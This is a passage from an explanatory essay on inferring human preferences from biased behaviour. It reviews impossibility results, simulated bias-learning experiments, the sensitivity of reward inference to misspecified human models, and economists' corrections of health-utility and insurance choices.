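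Their argument has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, because adding one short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward function", turns any such pair into a program for that behaviour. Second, a few short instructions turn a program for the behaviour into what they call a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a planner that outputs the behaviour with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both parts of that pair gives an anti-rational version.

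As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is a million bits long and each set of instructions takes 100 bits. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of this behaviour can be, but we can't learn anything from them about what the person wants.

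Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish the right explanation from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R are the true pair, reversing both gives the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs. A program needs no more code to pick the lowest score than to pick the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair, or at least one that people would find reasonable, is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, though they label this a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference. It would also reflect choices that the behaviour does not determine,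 since people from different cultures explain the same act differently and individuals change their minds about what is rational.

Their conclusion depends on this conjecture more than it may appear to. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the reasonable pair were 20 bits shorter than any degenerate pair, the prior would favour it over each of them by about a million to one. That could happen if the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour were to describe their wants and how they plan. But Christiano's picture of the brain counts against this, because a short description of many interacting processes would not separate wants from mistakes, and separating them would take more information. The mirror-image argument, which is more troubling for an assistant, does not need the conjecture.

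Referees raised some of these doubts in their reports on the submitted version (NeurIPS, 2018). One thought that the impossibility theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' result and that the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity. This referee at first called the assumption about complexity unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the score. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans.

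Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple when the measure also counts a program's running time, although two of the three need a planner that can read the code of the reward function. Requiring a simple reward function favours the pair whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the pair that rewards whatever the person does. A rule that the two must be about equally complex would exclude all three, but using one degenerate pair for half of the situations and another for the rest would get around it.

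### Assumptions that break the tie

The theorem allows the planner to be any function and assumes the observer sees only behaviour. An observer who could also observe the person's internal reasoning might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who must call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been playing as if he holds it. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from her cards that she is probably ahead, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that she is behind.

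Each version of the player can be written as a short program. The two programs make the same move, but anyone reading the code can see which player wants to win. This works only because the variables are named for what they represent, such as the cards or the opponent's behaviour, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that a planner and a reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy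 they produce, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. It also says that an observer who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward, but this is not true in general, because the indifferent planner produces the same policy for every reward.

One option is to assume a model of how the person plans, as the methods for known biases do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Tan, Mann and colleagues, models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their program can infer a goal from actions that fail to reach it, because its model allows for failures caused by limited foresight.

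Another option is to trust expressed regret. Suppose the smoker says on most mornings that he wishes he had not smoked, and a programmer adds the rule that sincere regret means the rejected option had the higher reward. This rules out the rational smoker in the table above. An anti-rational smoker and an indifferent one who would rather abstain both remain, but an assistant would throw away the cigarettes in either case, so it does not need to know which he is.

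The rule adds no new data, since the smoker's remarks were already part of his behaviour. It gives those remarks authority over the rest of his behaviour, which is open to question. His stated regret might itself be biased if, for instance, he says what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which changing the order of questions changed people's reports of their own values, and another which found that people have blind spots about their own biases.

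### Learning the planner from simulated behaviour

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether weaker assumptions would be enough. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so their program could not attribute a different bias to the person in each task. This assumption is not enough by itself, because an anti-rational planner can be just as consistent, so they added one of two others. They either gave the program the person's rewards for some of the tasks, or gave it no rewards and assumed that the person plans almost optimally.

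The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. A move sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator:

- an optimal planner
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a myopic planner that looks only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident planner that underestimates the chance of slipping
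- an underconfident planner that overestimates it.

Each kind of demonstrator came in two forms, making twelve in all. One form always took the action it estimated to be best, and the other chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The program received demonstrations from one demonstrator at a time, 8,000 from each, and every demonstration was a full policy for one grid.

The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation an exact planner uses to find the value of each square. The program learns the planner by adjusting the network until its output matches the demonstrations. It infers rewards by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards until the output matches.

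When some rewards were known, the program used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. When none were known, it first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations. Two baselines trained the same kind of network to imitate a planner, one optimal and the other Boltzmann-rational, and then held the network fixed. In another comparison, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an almost exact calculation that assumed no bias.

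They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The last column below gives their overall averages, and the other two average their separate results for the noise-free and noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Noise-free | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
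| Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learns the planner, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no bias assumed | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because it coped with both noise-free and noisy demonstrators. It was no better than assuming optimality on the noise-free ones, and with no rewards known, it barely beat the Boltzmann assumption on the noisy ones. The noisy hyperbolic discounters provide the clearest evidence that the network learned a bias. With some rewards known, it earned 98.5% for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, against 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption.

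Shah and colleagues also removed the initial training on optimal policies, so that nothing favoured a rational planner over any other. The average reward fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, but the program became better at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, its accuracy in predicting the optimal demonstrator's actions rose from 63.6% to 72.4%, the highest of any method. The reward score was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that whatever the network stored as "rewards" was useless to any planner except its own.

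The exact planner had the opposite problem. With the optimal demonstrator, it earned 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the demonstrator's actions, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible moves. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, so no method could predict actions very accurately. Still, a researcher who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have chosen the one that failed.

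From the exact planner's results, Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of the network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. In the main text they support this with the optimal demonstrator alone, comparing 98.1% for the exact planner with 86.9% for the network that knew some rewards and 86.2% for the network that knew none. (The last figure comes from a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn. The version they recommend earned 88.5%.)

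Their full results support the claim for the noise-free demonstrators, where the exact planner won in all six cases. With the noisy demonstrators, it lost to the network with known rewards in five of six cases, often by a wide margin. For example, it earned 8.7% for the noisy optimal demonstrator, while the network earned 91.4%. Averaged over all twelve cases, the exact planner was almost 18 points behind. The approximation did lower the reward, but exact planning with the wrong noise assumption usually lowered it much more. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner matched to the demonstrators' noise.

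The results also depend on favourable conditions in the simulation. Most of the demonstrators really were close to optimal. They also kept the same bias in every grid, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. The programmers wrote the true rewards, so they knew them. With human participants, a researcher can set the score in a game but cannot be sure that the player cares only about the score, so even "known" rewards involve a normative assumption.

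### Ambiguity that remains when the bias is known

Even knowing exactly how someone plans may not be enough to separate a bias from a preference. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a naive planner buys a membership and then goes home. The table compares the rewards in that example with rewards invented for a second person. Both people discount hyperbolically with k = 1, and going home is worth 0 to each.

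| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Benefit one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 |

As before, the first person values the full plan at 1 in advance but values exercising at −1 once she is in the gym. The second person does not plan to use a membership but likes having one, so she also values buying at 1. She values exercising at −1 too. Because these values match, the two people have the same choice probabilities. With β = 1, each buys the membership 73% of the time and, having bought it, exercises 27% of the time.

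Suppose an assistant tries to correct for the bias by replacing the hyperbolic curve with a patient exponential one, at γ = 0.9. For the first person, exercising is then worth −16 + 27 = 11, so the assistant should encourage her to stay. For the second it is still worth −1, so the assistant should let her go home. The assistant could not work out which person it is dealing with from any record of their behaviour at this gym.

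Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where each episode must end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor γ equals the hyperbolic factor for the first step, which is 0.5 in this example. The result covers naive and sophisticated planners, as well as "resolute" ones who stick to their first plan. It assumes unlimited data and a known discount curve.

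Their theorems cover one environment at a time, and here changing the environment can help. If the gym offered the later benefit without the exercise, the first person would gain from it and the second would not, so their choices could tell them apart. The second branch of the donut shop helped in a similar way with Alice, but no change of environment would distinguish a rational smoker from an anti-rational one.

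### Testing for a bias by intervening

Uncertainty also arises when the observer does not know the outcomes of a person's choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from experience which ones tend to succeed, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 70% and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time.

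Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish these two users by their picks, however many there are. In simulations with 10,000 sequences from each type of user, their classifiers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, even with sequences of 800 picks. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart. The problem is therefore less severe than Armstrong and Mindermann's, where the observer already knows everything about the environment.

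Confirmation bias behaves differently, because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more of its failures the user perceives as successes, so the user can become permanently attached to a bad option. It is an open question whether an observer could detect this from choices alone, but the model shows that intervening can reveal it. If the observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up while a biased one keeps choosing it. Sixteen forced failures in a row were enough to make the two types' next choices overlap by no more than 10%.

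A language model also served as the observer. At its best, it ranked biased users above unbiased ones 92% of the time, but it was less accurate at classifying each user as biased or unbiased because it set the threshold poorly.

The same test can fail completely for a bias that does not depend on belief. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures provide no evidence of the bias. Biechy and colleagues also acknowledge that the method would not be acceptable in practice. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and the researchers argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. Their guarantee also holds only when the user is one of the two types in the model. A real person might stay with a failing option out of habit, or because their goals have changed, and the test would count that person as biased.

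## How far off is the inferred reward when the bias model is wrong?

Researchers who assume a model of someone's biases will usually get part of it wrong, and they cannot work out which part from behaviour alone. Sometimes the mistake does little harm. A program that ignored the smoker's craving of 1.39 got his preference backwards, but if the craving had been 0.5, it would have correctly inferred that he preferred abstaining, only by 0.19 instead of 0.69. Measuring such errors requires knowing the true reward, so nearly all of the evidence comes from proofs and simulated people.

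### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biases by altering the Bellman equation, which describes how a rational planner works out the value of a situation. In words, a situation is worth the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, averaged over the possible results of that action:

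V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, r is the reward and γ is the exponential discount factor. Because V appears on both sides, a program starts with a guess for every state and recalculates until the values settle. A biased person does the same calculation with one part altered. Three of the alterations are:

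- illusion of control: replace P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a)^n / Σ P(s″ | s, a)^n
- loss aversion: replace r with ln(1 + r) for a gain and −c ln(1 + |r|) for a loss
- hyperbolic discounting: replace r + γV(s′) with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′))

Each formula has a number that sets the strength of the bias. With n = 2, someone believes that a move that works 80% of the time works 94% of the time. With c = 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Unlike the 1/(1 + kt) curve, where the discount depends on the number of days, the third formula bases it on the size of the future value. At k = 0.1 and with no immediate reward, a next state worth 10 counts as 5, and one worth 20 counts as about 6.7. Other alterations cover random choice, optimism, short planning horizons and a tendency to care only about the best moment of an experience.

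Chan and colleagues generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states each carried one of four possible rewards, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known reward and a known bias took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and a program used exact Bayesian inference to find the probability of each candidate. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave the true reward. Lower scores are better, and spreading the probability evenly over all 64 candidates scores ln 64, about 4.16. Chan and colleagues then repeated the test in a small icy grid and in a simulated driving task.

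### Worse than not inferring at all

When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, using the Boltzmann model with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This happens because a wrong model can make the program confident that the true reward is wrong. An even prior gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 64. If the program lowers that to 1 in 1,000 after watching the person, its log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9.

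In the icy grid, for example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is too far away for her to consider. The Boltzmann program assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the nearer reward is nearly as good as the farther one, or better.

In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues also tested programs that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Either the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead while the program assumed a steep discount, or the reverse. Both programs again did better than the Boltzmann one. These two biases are similar, so the result isn't evidence that a program could safely mistake temptation for optimism.

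### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues found that, with the correct model, some biased people were easier to learn from than rational people, whom they had expected to be the easiest. In the driving task, a driver wants to move into a lane of slower cars without losing speed. The program is given her whole reward except the weight she puts on speed, which it must infer from four possible values. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars whatever the weight. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she still merges when the weight is low, but when it is high enough she swerves off the road to overtake. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore learn something about the weight from her manoeuvre.

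| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Match with the true weights | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing evenly among four candidates gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the program learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. The other two columns come from a second method, which estimates the reward weights directly. A match of 1 means that the weights are in the right proportions, and a reward of 1 is the best possible drive. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, which gave it an advantage. The reward earned varied much less than the match, so wrong weights lowered the reward only a little on this stretch of road, though they might lower it more on another.

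Random error can be informative too. Suppose one option has a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other has a reward of 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first option, so an observer can't tell from her choices which reward it has. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its reward. An observer could then infer the reward from a long record of her choices, but only if the observer already knows β.

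In the random problems, when the program saw 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion led to better inference than rational behaviour at some strength. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias for this comparison, and many other strengths made inference worse. One of the most informative settings was an "illusion of control" with n = 0.1, which is the opposite of that bias, because someone with this setting treats an 80% chance of success as about 53%, as if her actions hardly mattered. The results therefore show that a bias can help an observer, but not that biases at their usual human strength do. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that using the extra information requires a precise model. They suggest that one way round this is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

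### A tiny model error with a huge effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the person's actions under their real policy and under the assumed one. It is zero only when the two policies match. They measured the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ, the unknown parameters of the reward function.

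Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to press a pedal. For any model the program assumes and any actions it has observed, there could be a person whose policy is almost identical to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers high numbers if the parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. She picks 1, and a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but a bias makes her a billion times more likely to pick from a sliver of the range next to 1. If the sliver is 10^−15 wide, she still picks from it less than once in a million choices. Everywhere else she behaves as the model predicts, and the KL divergence between her policy and the model's is only about 0.00001.

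Hong and colleagues accept that this person is contrived. Her bias is located exactly at the observed choice, and the program goes wrong only because it is given a choice that she would almost never make.

### A bound on the average error

Their second theorem is more hopeful because it averages over the data that the person is likely to produce:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

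The average on the right covers the states the person visits, and it compares the two policies at the person's true reward. The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of identifiability. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere like a dome, with a curvature of at least c. The curve has one peak, so no distant value of θ can fit the action equally well. A larger c means a sharper peak, and a small error in the model cannot move a sharp peak far.

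We can calculate the bound for the smoker. Let θ be his lead for abstaining, whose true value is ln 2. Suppose the program considers leads from −ln 2 to ln 2 and has unlimited data, but ignores his craving. The fourth column is the square root of the bound.

| Craving | KL divergence | c | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.39 | 0.23 | 0.099 | 2.2 | 1.39 |

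The bound is almost exact for the small craving but useless for the large one, because no two leads in the program's range differ by more than 1.39.

In practice, nobody can calculate the divergence for a real person, because it depends on what the model would predict given the person's true reward, which is unknown. A good fit to behaviour is no evidence that the divergence is small, since a program can predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly from the wrong reward.

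Log-concavity can also fail, though it sounds like a natural condition. It requires that an action which becomes less likely as θ rises never becomes more likely again as θ rises further. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never turn someone towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make very bad inferences without knowing it.

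For some biases, they also limit the divergence itself. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, a largest reward of 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is about 667. These settings resemble the paper's gridworld, where the squared reward error could never exceed 9. The limit shrinks in proportion to the bias, but here it is far too loose to guarantee anything.

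### Tests in grids, a video game and human data

Experiments better indicate how large the error usually is. The gridworld had three layouts, with a distant goal whose reward was unknown, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava to avoid. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too steeply, while the program assumed neither bias. In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

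The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some of the simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters push sideways, and others were still learning the game.

For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitation as the true human policy and mixed it with near-perfect play in different proportions to make a series of models for the program to use. The program inferred the landing pad's position more accurately when the model contained more of the human policy.

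This test made improvement easier than it would be in practice. Each model in the series moved straight towards the policy that had produced the data, and the program had only one number to infer in each task. A researcher improving a real model may fix one bias and leave another in place, which can make the inferred reward worse if the two partly cancel. Suppose the smoker's craving raises the pull of a cigarette by 1.39 and his exaggerated fear of illness lowers it by 1.2. A program that ignores both biases is off by 0.19, but one that corrects only for the craving is off by 1.2.

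### Why other theorems are less hopeful

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by the decisions it leads to. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still work, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The smoker with a craving of 0.5 meets this condition, because he abstains on 55% of evenings, but the smoker with a craving of 1.39 does not.

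Ranking every policy correctly is harder than finding the best one, and it matters when the best policy is not available. For ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error for either aim. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions do.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not always lead to nearly correct decisions. They had previously presumed that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However close the assumed discount factor is to the person's own, the distance between the inferred reward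 and the true one can be about 0.5. Small errors about what actions do can have the same effect.

The discounting result depends on rewards that cancel at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose option X gives a reward of 990 today and a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow, while option Y gives a reward of 5 today. At γ = 0.99, X is worth 990 − 990 = 0. At γ = 0.98, it is worth 990 − 980 = 10, so someone who discounts at 0.98 chooses X. A program that assumes γ = 0.99 infers from this choice that X is worth at least 5 at that discount factor, although its true value there is 0. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller mismatch would have the same effect.

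Another of their theorems covers small errors of any kind in the observed policy. At β = 1, a smoker who prefers abstaining by 0.001 abstains on 50.025% of evenings, and one who prefers smoking by 0.001 abstains on 49.975%. A bias that shifts the frequency by 0.05 percentage points can therefore make one look like the other. The two smokers are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, since they rank the options in opposite orders, but the squared error, by Hong and colleagues' measure, is 0.000004.

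The theorems are therefore compatible, partly because they measure error differently and partly because they cover different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. This excludes sums that cancel at the assumed discount factor, because adding them to a reward leaves the fit unchanged. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so a single bad pair is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no problem.

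Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in real problems, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. But they point out that narrowing the set of candidate rewards can remove their negative results. For example, if only one step in a task can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because no other reward can cancel it out. It is hard to know, though, that the person's true reward is still among the candidates.

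Neither measure exactly matches the harm a person would suffer. If an assistant infers the reverse of the nearly indifferent smoker's preference, he loses only 0.001 an evening, even though Skalse and Abate's distance is at its maximum. Hong and colleagues' measure can understate the harm, since they concede that a small error in the reward can grow into a large loss in a new environment. This is a serious limitation because acting in new environments is one of the main reasons to infer a reward instead of copying the person's behaviour.

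### Options the person never had

A program can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she does not notice the cheaper, larger packet in a dull wrapper. Since she saw only one packet, her purchase does not show which of the two she would prefer. A program that assumes she saw both will take every such purchase as further evidence that she likes flashy packaging.

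Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best route from her own list of routes, and the program interpreted her choice as if it came from a different list. Regret here is the reward lost by acting on that inference instead of the one the program would have made from the correct list, so it can be negative. Each average covers 24 trials.

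| Was the best route on her list? | The program's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes she did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the program did. A few cases with very high regret raised the average in the last row, where the worst regret was 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person has two bad routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less of it. The program's model of her options omits the other route and wrongly includes several shorter ones with less lava. The program therefore infers that she likes both lava and long walks, when she actually dislikes both.

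The top two averages are equal in size but opposite in sign because swapping the two lists turns an omission into an addition and a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each pairing of lists is as likely as its reverse. Real mistakes are unlikely to balance this way. For example, a program that doesn't account for the limits of human attention will mostly add options the person never considered.

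They suggest giving the program a long list when in doubt, because this makes the most harmful combination less likely. The experiment offers little evidence that extra options help, since an average of −0.04 over 24 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.49, is indistinguishable from zero. A long list also misleads the program about the peanuts.

A further test used a more realistic bias. The person assumed that every route had to end at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests, so she crossed lava to get there. The program inferred her preferences on the assumption that she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could check its list with the person, in this case by asking whether she knew she could stop somewhere else.

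## How much does correction change estimates for real people?

Economists who study patients, employees and shoppers have no programmed reward to check their estimates against. Instead, they measure how much people's ordinary choices differ from a *benchmark*, which is another choice or calculation that they treat as free of the bias.

The benchmark may be the choice people make after getting better information, or one they make in advance, such as a limit they set today on tomorrow's phone use. Researchers may also fit a model of the bias and use it to calculate what people would have chosen without it. Some studies combine these methods.

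### Correcting a patient's answer

Health economists score medical conditions on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the *probability equivalence* method, an analyst asks a patient to choose between living with a condition for certain and taking a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient. The analyst adjusts p until the patient is indifferent. Under expected utility, the treatment is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the condition must also be worth p. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.90, the condition scores 0.90.

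That score may be too high. Someone who is very averse to losses might refuse a 10% risk of death even if the condition were quite bad. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose using prospect theory to correct such answers for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. They recommend the correction when the analyst can't sort out the biases in conversation with the patient.

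A later paper, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, sets out the formula. It assumes that the patient takes the condition as a reference point, so that full health is a gain and death is a loss. If the condition is worth u, the gain is 1 − u and the loss is u. The patient is indifferent when the two balance:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

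Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the probability-weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates from 1992 were 0.61 for the parameter of w⁺, 0.69 for the parameter of w⁻, and 2.25 for λ. With these values, a 90% chance of full health is weighted as 0.71 and a 10% chance of death as 0.17. The corrected utility is therefore 0.71/(0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65.

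Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and correcting for probability weighting alone would give 0.81, so the two biases contribute about equally. Correcting for both matters when a health service decides what to pay for. If the value of a health state is proportional to how long it lasts, curing the condition for ten years is worth one year of full health at the uncorrected score and three and a half years at the corrected one.

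The 2001 paper tested whether correction made different methods agree. In the *certainty equivalence* method, the probability stays fixed and the person names the certain outcome they consider as good as the gamble. Under expected utility, certainty equivalence and probability equivalence should give the same score, but probability equivalence usually gives a higher one. In the paper's experiment, the correction removed this difference.

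The 2005 study was less favourable to correction. Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods to ask 65 economics students in Murcia about two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. Of the 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, 44 showed a significant difference under expected utility, and correction with the 1992 parameters reduced this only to 33. The gap between probability equivalence and certainty equivalence remained in three of six cases. In a much easier test, the researchers chose the parameters that made the five methods agree best, and 15 differences remained.

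Two of the methods gave different results for the milder health state, which involved some trouble with walking and washing, along with moderate pain and anxiety. In the first, the median student was indifferent at p = 0.72 for 38 years in this state. The second compared two gambles, each with death as the other outcome. The median student judged a 35% chance of 38 years in this state to be as good as a 17% chance of 38 years in full health. Without correction, this second answer gives a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49.

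With the 1992 parameters, the 0.72 estimate falls to 0.44. The 0.49 estimate rises to 0.70 if death is the reference point for both gambles, because the weighting function gives a 17% probability a weight of 24% and leaves 35% almost unchanged. The method that gave the lower estimate now gives the higher one, and the gap is about as wide as before. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that these students overweighted small probabilities less than people in earlier studies had. An analyst who uses the 1992 parameters assumes that a patient's biases match those of participants in a different experiment.

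### Health plans that employees misunderstood

People choosing insurance can make the same kind of mistake as in the trip to the closed café. Someone who pays extra for a generous plan may fear large medical bills or misunderstand the cheaper plan. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, tried to separate these explanations at a firm with more than 50,000 employees. The employees chose between a generous plan and a high-deductible plan, which had lower premiums but left them to pay more of their own medical bills. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments.

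Handel and Kolstad surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees soon after they had chosen a health plan, and linked each person's answers to the firm's records of plan choices and medical claims. About 20% wrongly believed that the generous plan gave access to more care, and another 30% weren't sure. Employees who misunderstood the plans were much more likely to pick the generous one than employees with similar medical costs who understood them.

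The researchers then estimated how averse to risk the employees were, expressed as the largest loss an average employee would accept on a coin toss that could also win $1,000. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. The estimate was $367 using only the firm's records. It rose to $812 when the model allowed for inertia, which the researchers measured by comparing new employees with existing ones, who could stay in last year's plan by doing nothing. It rose to $913 when the model also included survey data on poor information and expected hassle.

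Most of the change came from accounting for inertia, which required no survey. The model measures risk aversion with a coefficient, which was 0.0016 in the estimate from records alone. Accounting for inertia reduced it to about a seventh of that, 0.00023 (equivalent to the $812 loss), and adding the survey measures more than halved what remained, to about 0.000095 (the $913 loss).

Compared with a hypothetical employee who knows the terms of both plans and expects no extra hassle from the cheaper one, the average employee gave up $1,694 to have the generous plan. This estimate depends on comparing people who already differed in what they knew, because the researchers did not inform a random group of employees and watch them choose again. If cautious people also tended to be badly informed, the model could attribute some of their caution to ignorance. Employees might also have known less about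 the cheaper plan because they had already rejected it. Handel and Kolstad ran several analyses to address such concerns. In the journal version (Handel and Kolstad, 2015), they also find that information and hassle are important predictors of choice.

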